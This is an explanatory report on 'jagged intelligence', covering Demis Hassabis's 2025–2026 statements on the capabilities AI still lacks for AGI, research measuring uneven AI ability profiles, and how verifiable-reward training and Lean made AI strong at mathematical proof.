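# Jagged intelligence and the capabilities Demis Hassabis says AI still lacks

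## What Hassabis said in 2026 and what he means by AGI

Jagged intelligence is an uneven profile of abilities, in which an AI system performs far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and led it under Google until August 2026, uses the idea to explain why current systems fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. In May 2026 he described AI as strong at tasks such as mathematical proof, but weak at understanding the physical world, at planning over long periods and at memory. He still expected AGI around 2030, "plus or minus a year", he told Fast Company in *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026).

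This description combines remarks from separate conversations. On 19 May 2026, a few hours after the opening show of Google's yearly developer conference, I/O, Hassabis said that "areas of science and math are being accelerated" and that an AGI "is going to have to understand the physical world" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). He discussed planning and memory in an interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor. In the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, he describes long-term reasoning, "some aspects of memory" and continual learning as "still unsolved". Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from use after the main training has ended. His usual example of AI's mathematical strength is the gold medals that AI systems won on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad,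 a contest for the world's best school students. He cited them on a DeepMind podcast in December 2025, which Versolexis transcribed.

Hassabis closed I/O with the line that drew the most attention, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Technology writers often use "singularity" for a point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, but Hassabis means the era around the arrival of AGI. At Stanford that same week, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), he explained the remark as an imagined look back from ten years on. On another stage he said he expected gradual upgrades rather than a single abrupt disruption, according to PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he calls his terms "a little bit provocative" and says he wanted governments and economists to take the matter more seriously. That is a reason to read the phrase as a call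 for attention and to look for his forecast in the dates he gives. Those dates have moved. He told Axios that 2029 had become a possibility, and by October he was speaking of two to three years, as 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, made video games in the 1990s and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience, studying the link between memory and imagination. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. The laboratory became known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The business plan he took to investors in 2010 was to solve intelligence, then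 use it to solve everything else. He told the Stanford audience that the first step meant building AGI.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the models and the research. In a message to staff, published by Google in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Hassabis writes that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Nolan (2026) described the move as formalising a shift away from daily management. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, went further, saying that Kavukcuoglu had really been running the laboratory all along. Axios, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis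 Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), saw trouble in the move and placed it in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. The change is relevant to weighing his forecasts because he made the May statements as chief executive, on the day of a product launch, and the October ones as a chair without daily duties, though still a senior officer of the same company.

### How the systems he describes learn

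Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards while people use the model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text, images or video from very large collections. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that pretraining's success was probably his only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years. He had not expected that a system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation.

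Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, adjusting it towards whatever earns a reward. DeepMind first tested it on Pong, the 1970s video game with two bats and a ball. The system received only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen and no information about the ball's position or speed. For what Hassabis remembers as two to six months, it could not win a single point and lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. It then began to win points, and eventually whole games. With language models, part of the reward comes from human testers who approve or reject answers. Hassabis suspects that this feedback gives the model a little of the testers' grasp of the real world, though it can convey only very limited information.

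An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Hassabis says DeepMind's game-playing programs were already agents, and a large part of his confidence in May 2026 came from the usefulness of newer ones. He puts less trust in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. According to 程, he regards the industry's race for scores on GPQA (science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software) as tuning for narrow tasks, which leaves the question of general intelligence open.

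### The human brain as the standard

Hassabis gave his fullest definition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He told the journalist Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". That includes the best that any person has done. Proving a conjecture is not enough, because people also come up with the conjectures worth proving, which he considers much harder. The equivalent in physics is a new theory on the scale of general relativity, and in art it is a new genre rather than a skilful pastiche. He also takes "general" to mean that the system can acquire new knowledge in any domain.

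Hassabis compares AI with the brain because the brain shows what is possible. Einstein developed relativity with a human brain, so a brain-like system can make such discoveries, even if rarely, and a machine that never could would be missing something. Hassabis has reasoned this way for a long time. When he was a student at Cambridge, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and Kasparov impressed him more. Deep Blue searched by brute force, using rules of thumb that its programmers had written by hand. Kasparov competed with it on roughly equal terms, using a mind that could also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics. Hassabis concluded that Deep Blue lacked something, regardless of the result.

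Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do everything on this list would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because he keeps that word for abilities no human has, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions or plugging weather satellites directly into one's brain. This only partly answers the objection. Some person has done each thing on his list, but no one has done them all, and a machine with Einstein's physics and Mozart's music would outdo every individual who has ever lived. His standard for AGI is everything the human brain is capable of, which is far more than a typical person or even a typical expert can do.

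Other people's dates for AGI may therefore refer to a different event. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Kantrowitz that the term was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree the field had already passed it. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". When Fast Company reported Hassabis's 2030 forecast, it defined AGI as AI that at least matches human thinking across an array of domains, which is much easier to reach than what he described in Davos. The same article reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng expects AGI to be decades away, so informed people disagree widely about the date as well as the definition. Hassabis has proposed an Einstein test, which is whether a system given only the physics known in 1901 could discover what Einstein began publishing in 1905. He says today's systems "clearly can't".

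Hassabis's definition leaves it unclear whether AGI requires physical skill. In Davos he added "physical intelligence" to the cognitive abilities, with elite athletes as his example, and said that robotics was still a long way off. In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he defined AGI only by the cognitive capabilities of the brain. A system could plausibly meet the July definition by understanding how objects move and what causes what, without being able to catch a ball. Under the Davos definition, AGI would also have to wait for progress in robotics. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* summarises another interview from 2026, in which he asks for understanding of the physical world and mentions robots as one of the things that depend on it. That is closer to the July definition.

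### The missing capabilities, January 2025 to May 2026

Hassabis has named the gaps between current AI and AGI many times, and his lists differ. The earliest list in this report is from Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. The December 2025 podcast has a transcript and a listener's summary on the EA Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*. Stellar Moments summarised a January 2026 interview with Bloomberg. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* and Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reported his speech at a summit in New Delhi that February.

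Among the terms Hassabis uses, hierarchical planning means splitting a goal into subgoals, and those into smaller steps. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene or environment changes, often in response to actions. The context window is the amount of text or other input that a model can process at once. Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean that a system performs equally well on different tasks, or different wordings of one task, that a person would find equally hard.

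| Occasion | What he named as missing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, interview in London | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses | Kantrowitz |
| December 2025, DeepMind podcast | Consistency, continual learning, world models | Versolexis |
| January 2026, Bloomberg | Scientific creativity, continual learning, consistency, world models, long-term planning | Stellar Moments |
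| January 2026, Davos | Continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026, New Delhi | Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency | Business Chief |
| 2026, Y Combinator | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory | StationLM |
| May 2026, Google I/O | Understanding the physical world, original discovery (the Einstein test) | Albergotti, PCMag |

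Planning is the most consistent item in Hassabis's lists of what AI lacks. In Davos he gave the example of a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. He said people make such plans without much effort, while AI systems could plan only over short periods.

Hassabis also still says AI lacks memory, but his term for it has changed. In January 2025 he spoke of long-term memory, and since December 2025 he has mostly spoken of continual learning. According to the EA Forum summary, he sometimes seems to use the two terms interchangeably, but they are different things, and he distinguished them himself in Davos. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which he described as "baby steps" towards a model that learns about its user. He wanted to go beyond putting a person's data into the context window and find a technique that changes the model itself over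 time, which had "not been cracked yet". He treated the context window as a separate problem, and said a better system would store only what is important, as he believes the brain does. When he calls AI weak at memory, then, he may mean that it stores information inefficiently or that its weights do not change with experience.

Hassabis mentioned reasoning first in January 2025, but his later lists include it only as "long-term reasoning". The Olympiad medals, which he was citing by the end of that year, are outside evidence of a real change. He still makes part of the old complaint, now as a point about consistency. On the December podcast he said that the same systems made "fairly trivial mistakes" on logic problems when a question was posed in a certain way, and that they could not yet play a decent game of chess. He used the phrase "jagged intelligences" in the same passage. Inconsistency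 was one defect among several in January 2025, but in May 2026 he described the other gaps as examples of jaggedness.

Understanding of the physical world is the new item on Hassabis's lists of missing capabilities, although TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis* calls world models his longest-standing passion. In Davos he argued that Veo, Google's video generator, had learned a kind of intuitive physics because it could produce ten or twenty seconds of liquids and objects moving in ways that look realistic. He conceded that the physics was not completely accurate.

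In the Bloomberg interview in January 2026, Hassabis called inventing hypotheses the biggest gap, but four weeks later in New Delhi it was not among the three gaps he named. Nothing happened in those weeks that would have closed it, and in May he was again saying that current systems fail the Einstein test. He also dropped world models from the New Delhi list. The lists probably differ because they come from spoken answers of varying length to different interviewers, so a single omission means little.

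### How much he thinks is missing

In Davos, Hassabis said he was sure that large foundation models, the broad models that come out of pretraining, would be a key component of the final AGI system, but he considered it an open question whether they would be the only one. He contrasted his view with that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who he said thinks of such models as a dead end. In the Y Combinator interview, as quoted by The AI Corner, he could not imagine the field finding out in a couple of years that it had taken the wrong approach, but he said "one or 2 things" might still be missing.

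Hassabis's estimates of how many more breakthroughs AGI needs vary a little. He told Bloomberg it would take fewer than five, and saw about an even chance that transformers, the network design behind today's language models, would be enough on their own. In Davos he said one or two big breakthroughs, and that if pushed he would bet against scale alone being enough. He told the investor Harry Stebbings, in an interview also on Versolexis, that each new generation of models no longer brought the enormous jumps of the early years, but that the returns from more computing power were still very substantial.

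Hassabis looks to DeepMind's earlier work for the missing part. AlphaGo and AlphaFold were hybrids that combined neural networks with other methods. AlphaGo, for example, used a search procedure that played out many possible continuations before picking a move. His precedent for continual learning is AlphaGo's successors, which kept learning on top of what they already knew. They did so in board games, with fixed rules and clear results, and he admits that it "remains to be seen" whether the techniques carry over to the messy real world.

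These views suit Hassabis's employer. If AGI needs new ideas as well as scale, the laboratory with the broadest research staff has the advantage, and he says in several of these interviews that this is Google's. That does not make him wrong, and giving transformers alone an even chance of reaching AGI is not very promotional. But he has a stake in this judgement, which is about research that nobody has done yet.

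Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs could deal with five or six gaps because the gaps overlap. In Davos he presented world models as the way to long-term planning, since a system that can predict the results of its actions can try out many courses before it takes one. Later, at I/O, he imagined AI that plans in pictures instead of words. Solving continual learning would also provide much of what he means by memory. On this reading, his low number rests on a guess about how the abilities depend on one another. If a good world model did little to improve long-term planning, AI would need more breakthroughs.

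## How jaggedness is defined and measured

The word "jagged" came into AI research from a 2023 study of office work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested how GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, changed the work of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short lesson on how to instruct it. Some consultants did 18 small tasks involved in inventing a product and bringing it to market. Others had to solve a business case by combining information from a spreadsheet and interviews, a task the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

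Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that on the product tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, were 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of those without AI gave the correct answer, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The researchers wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. MIT Sloan reports that the frontier's position was not obvious even to highly skilled workers. The average drop of 19 points on the business case shows how much harm misplaced trust can do, but it is little evidence of how often this happens at work, since the researchers picked a task that the AI would fail. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so these figures do not describe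 current models.

Researchers observed jaggedness before it had that name. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that computers needed far less computation for high-level reasoning than for basic perception. They also mention GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

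Dell'Acqua's frontier separated tasks, whereas "jagged intelligence" describes the AI system itself. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the phrase to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In December 2025 Karpathy returned to the idea in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, where he compared language models to summoned ghosts rather than animals. He sees no reason to expect models and humans to have the same strengths, because evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while training shapes models to imitate text, earn rewards in puzzles and win users' votes. Hassabis was also using the phrase by that month, and he added his own judgement that a general system should not have such gaps in its abilities.

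Researchers now use "jaggedness" to mean several things. A table in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) includes both differences between types of task and cases in which a model becomes less accurate when it has more time to reason. Hassabis mostly means differences between abilities, such as mathematics and planning, and inconsistency within a single ability.

### Mean, spread and minimum

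Comparing abilities requires a common scale, such as a simple score where 1 is human level. Jaggedness is then the spread of a system's scores, measured by the standard deviation, or their typical distance from the mean. The table compares two imaginary systems with five abilities each.

| System | Scores | Mean | Spread | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1.6, 1.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
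| Even | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The uneven system has the higher mean, although the even one is better at three of the five abilities. If the uneven system's best score rose from 1.6 to 2.6, its mean would reach 1.0, which is human level, without any improvement in its weakest ability. If scores were capped at 1, so that superhuman skill added nothing extra, the uneven system's mean would fall to 0.64, below the even one's.

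Hassabis's standard for AGI depends on a system's lowest scores, because he asks for every human cognitive capability. In practice he objects to the low points of a jagged profile, and his standard does not strictly require a smooth one. If a score of 1 is human level, a system with scores from 1 to 5 would qualify despite being extremely jagged, while a perfectly smooth system that scored 0.2 on everything would fall far short.

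Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn this into a formula. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They limit each result to between -3 and 3 so that one extreme score cannot dominate. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results. They illustrate it with two Google models and two tests, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. The index fell to 0.91, mainly because the newer model did better on the puzzles.

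Two tests are far too few to show a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The index also depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The human average for AIME comes from students strong enough to qualify for the contest. Compared with the general public, Gemini 3 Pro would presumably reach the cut-off of 3 in mathematics, and its index would be about 1.3.

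### Scores for whole profiles

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already published a much broader measurement, *A Definition of AGI*, in October 2025. The paper's 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", a lower bar than Hassabis's. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on human mental tests and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

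| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost. It lost another 7 on speed, and 6 each on working memory, retrieval and vision. These scores are more than a year old, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

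Because the ten abilities count equally, the gaps Hassabis emphasises have very different weights. Memory storage is a whole category, but planning is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. Intuitive physics appears mainly as a test of noticing implausible events in videos, one of five tasks in a component worth 4 points. A system could in principle score above 90 without the understanding of the physical world Hassabis asks for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the theory of human abilities may be independent of AI, but adapting the tests and setting the weights are choices its users have to disclose. It also notes that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

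Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's profile alongside its total score, because a system with 90 points and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, developers put an entire codebase into the context window because the model cannot learn it permanently. These workarounds make a system look more general than it is and can lead people to expect AGI too early.

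*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) tries to build the warning into the score by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means. A generalised mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest scores, and as p goes towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. GPT-5 scores 58 at p = 1 (a point more than in the table above), 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0 and approximately zero at p = −0.5. Averaged over all values of p from −1 to 1, GPT-5 gets 24 and GPT-4 gets 7.

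The direction of this result is convincing, but the exact figures are not, because they depend on how zeros are handled. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. A placeholder a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's score of 16. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. That change adds 3 points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean to around 54. A measure close to the lowest score is therefore likely to move little for long periods and then jump when the weakest ability improves.

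In March 2026, Hassabis's own laboratory, DeepMind, proposed a different way to measure profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), co-written by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Evaluators would give a system private tests of each faculty, give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

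A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. Hassabis sets a still higher standard. The framework has no separate faculty for creativity, so it has none for inventing hypotheses, an ability Hassabis says AI lacks. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure creativity objectively, but they include related abilities such as cognitive flexibility.

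This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Many of the tests did not exist when the paper came out. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the areas where tests were most lacking, and announced $200,000 in prizes for people who could design new ones. Two of the abilities Hassabis most often calls missing, continual learning and planning, fall into these areas, so his claims about them rest on less systematic measurement than his claims about mathematics.

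### What the August 2026 profiles found

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, measured six real systems using 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much of each ability every question required, from 0 to 5. A statistical model then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty at which that system starts to fail. Similarly, the height a high jumper can clear predicts the next jump better than the percentage of past jumps that succeeded.

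The table gives averages over the six systems. Instrumental reasoning here means using actions and objects to reach a goal, and object permanence is knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight.

| Ability | Estimated level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
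| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The lowest three abilities fit Hassabis's description well, since they concern planning and the behaviour of objects, but the evidence is less solid than the middle column suggests. The systems correctly answered almost the same share of questions involving planning (57.3%) as of those involving language (58.8%). The large difference in the estimates comes from how the statistical model attributes failures to the abilities that a question requires, and the bottom three abilities were the hardest to separate from the others. Only object permanence is clearly weak on both measures. Prunty and colleagues also do not assume that a given level is equally hard for every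 ability, and they have no human scores for comparison.

The choice of systems also limits the result. The three OpenAI models were all small (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini), and the strongest of the six systems was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored 4.25 for planning, while the next best system scored 2.37, but object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among Gemini's weakest abilities. Planning may therefore be improving faster than the understanding of objects, though this comparison depends on a single model.

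### Holes within a single ability

A profile gives one number for each ability, but an AI's accuracy can vary widely between tasks that draw on the same ability. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows how with a simple mathematical model. All possible tasks lie along a line, and neighbouring tasks have related answers. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random, and estimates the others from the nearest known point on each side. Its expected squared error is the distance to the left-hand point times the distance to the right-hand point, divided by the length of the gap between them. This error is zero at a known point, largest in the middle of a gap, and averages one sixth of the gap's length. Random scattering leaves some long gaps, where the AI performs worst on average.

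Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag between pylons. Suppose spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Someone who can safely cross gaps of up to 6 metres would be right to stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average looks safe. With randomly placed pylons, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark can mislead in the same way if it draws its questions mostly from areas that the AI knows well.

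In the analogy, more training adds pylons. Doubling their number shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling up AI reduces error without making it more even, which would explain why benchmark scores can improve while surprising failures continue. This holds for relative unevenness, but every span is now under 6 metres, so the cautious walker can cross. Whether the remaining jaggedness is harmful depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

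Gans chose these assumptions because they make the mathematics tractable, but his results depend heavily on one of them, that new knowledge arrives at random, in the same pattern as the old. A developer who filled the longest gaps first would get a more even system, and Gans treats this as an investment separate from scale. Users can also benefit without any improvement in the AI if they can see which gaps are short and which are long. They can then use the AI on the short gaps and do the rest themselves.

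### Reworded questions and the last 5%

Holes of this kind would explain why, as Hassabis complains, an AI can fail an easy question when the wording changes. The natural test is to ask the same question in several ways and count how often the answer changes. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rewording questions to detect models whose developers trained them on questions very similar to those on the test.

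Published results of this kind for 2026 models are scarce. The nearest is a test of position bias, which measures how often a model changes its choice when the same options appear in a different order. In April 2026 the best of 27 models did so 19.8% of the time, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The figure is striking because changing the order is a smaller alteration than changing the words. But a switch between two equally good options does little harm, and the test does not measure how often models fail at easy arithmetic or logic. Burnell and colleagues add that even without rewording, a system can produce "wildly different results" when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. One test run may therefore be a poor guide to what a user will get.

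Hassabis thinks this unreliability has large economic consequences. In the Bloomberg interview, according to Stellar Moments, he said it was "no good" for an agent to be good at 95% of a task if people want to "fire and forget". He was replying to Anthropic head Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Hassabis expected this to take much longer because he saw the systems of January 2026 as assistants that still needed a person to finish the task.

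His argument is strongest where nobody knows in advance which 5% will go wrong, because then a person has to check everything. If the weak parts are known, the person can do those and delegate the rest. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to put to use than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. Employers also don't expect complete reliability from people. They can delegate to staff who make mistakes because they have a fair idea of what those mistakes will be. Delegating to AI therefore requires either fewer weaknesses or better warning of where they are.

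### The human yardstick and the general factor

Morris and colleagues accept that jaggedness is an "inherently anthropocentric" concept. People would also look very uneven if they were measured against a language model's recall of facts. Nobody is equally good at everything, so they use the average of many people as their baseline and call a model smooth if it has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They believe jaggedness will last, but concede that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacks.

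This objection is right about the word, but it barely weakens Hassabis's argument. He defines AGI by the human mind, so human ability is the right standard for his forecast. Employers also designed most jobs around what people can do, so an AI that takes over such a job will run into trouble where it falls below human level. Inconsistency can be identified without comparing AI to humans. If a model gives different answers to two wordings of a factual question that has one right answer, at least one of its answers is wrong.

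A more serious challenge is that benchmark scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists explain with a single general factor. Something similar seems to hold for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in pretraining. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which successive leading models have scored steadily higher. If one factor drives all these scores, it could be misguided to talk of separate missing capabilities.

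Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reject the idea that intelligence is one underlying property. They compared model rankings on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models that scored higher on one did not reliably score higher on the other. This evidence is modest because voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability. They make a stronger theoretical argument that users cannot tell from an average score what to expect from a model, because two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

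Much of the conflict disappears because a general factor describes how models rank against each other, while jaggedness describes how one model's abilities compare with people's. Suppose the uneven system described earlier has a successor that is 25% better at everything, with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.38. The successor scores higher on every benchmark, as expected if there is a general factor. Yet its weakest ability is still far below human level, and its spread has grown from 0.51 to 0.64. The six systems in Prunty and colleagues show a similar pattern. They differ in overall level, but their profiles have very similar shapes, with larger differences between abilities than between systems.

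A general factor does affect how the gaps might close. If all abilities improve together, the weakest will eventually reach human level through ordinary progress, with no need for the breakthroughs that Hassabis expects. The evidence differs by ability. Planning improved sharply in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six systems, but long-term memory storage stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the total score doubled. New kinds of task can also expose weaknesses in a model with a high general score. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Doroshenko's listing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments. Newer models have since done far better on ARC-AGI-3, so this gap did not last long.

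## Why AI became strong at mathematical proof

Computers can check a mathematical proof quickly and almost without error, but they can't do this for most other work. Developers use this advantage in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a software test, determines whether an attempt earns a reward. Each check takes little computing, so developers can run millions of them, and a proof checker rejects wrong reasoning however convincing it sounds.

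### How the training works

During training, the model writes many attempts at each problem, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. A program checks whether each attempt is correct. The training system then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and repeats the process with the next problem.

The basic formula for this shift is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the probabilities with which a model chooses what to do. For n attempts at one problem, it is:

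Δθ = η × (1/n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change in them, x for the problem and yᵢ for attempt number i. The reward rᵢ is 1 if that attempt passed and 0 if it failed, and r̄ is the average reward of all n attempts. The term π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. Σ sums over all the attempts, and η sets the step size. The weights change to make attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

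Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the formula multiplies each success by 0.75 and each failure by −0.25. Suppose also that the model is very simple, with a single weight that decides between two methods, only one of which works. If it chose the working method 25% of the time, one update with a step size of 1 would raise that to about 29% (using the standard logistic formula to turn the weight into a probability).

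If the same model had started with a 0.1% success rate, all eight attempts would almost certainly have failed. Every reward would then equal the average, so every multiplier would be zero and the weights would not change. Training therefore works only on problems the model can already solve sometimes, and pretraining on written mathematics gets it to that point. DeepMind's Pong player had the same problem during the months when it could not win a point.

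The formula also applies one multiplier to a whole attempt, so when a proof fails, its sound steps become less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. These wrong adjustments mostly cancel out over many attempts, but training needs more attempts when each one is longer.

### Formal proof in Lean

If a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, although a lucky guess will also pass. A proof is harder to mark because every step has to be right and two correct proofs may look nothing alike. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, solves this by making every step explicit. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the definition of an even number as a whole number added to itself. If a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which fits the definition. Lean's kernel, a small checking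 program, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked.

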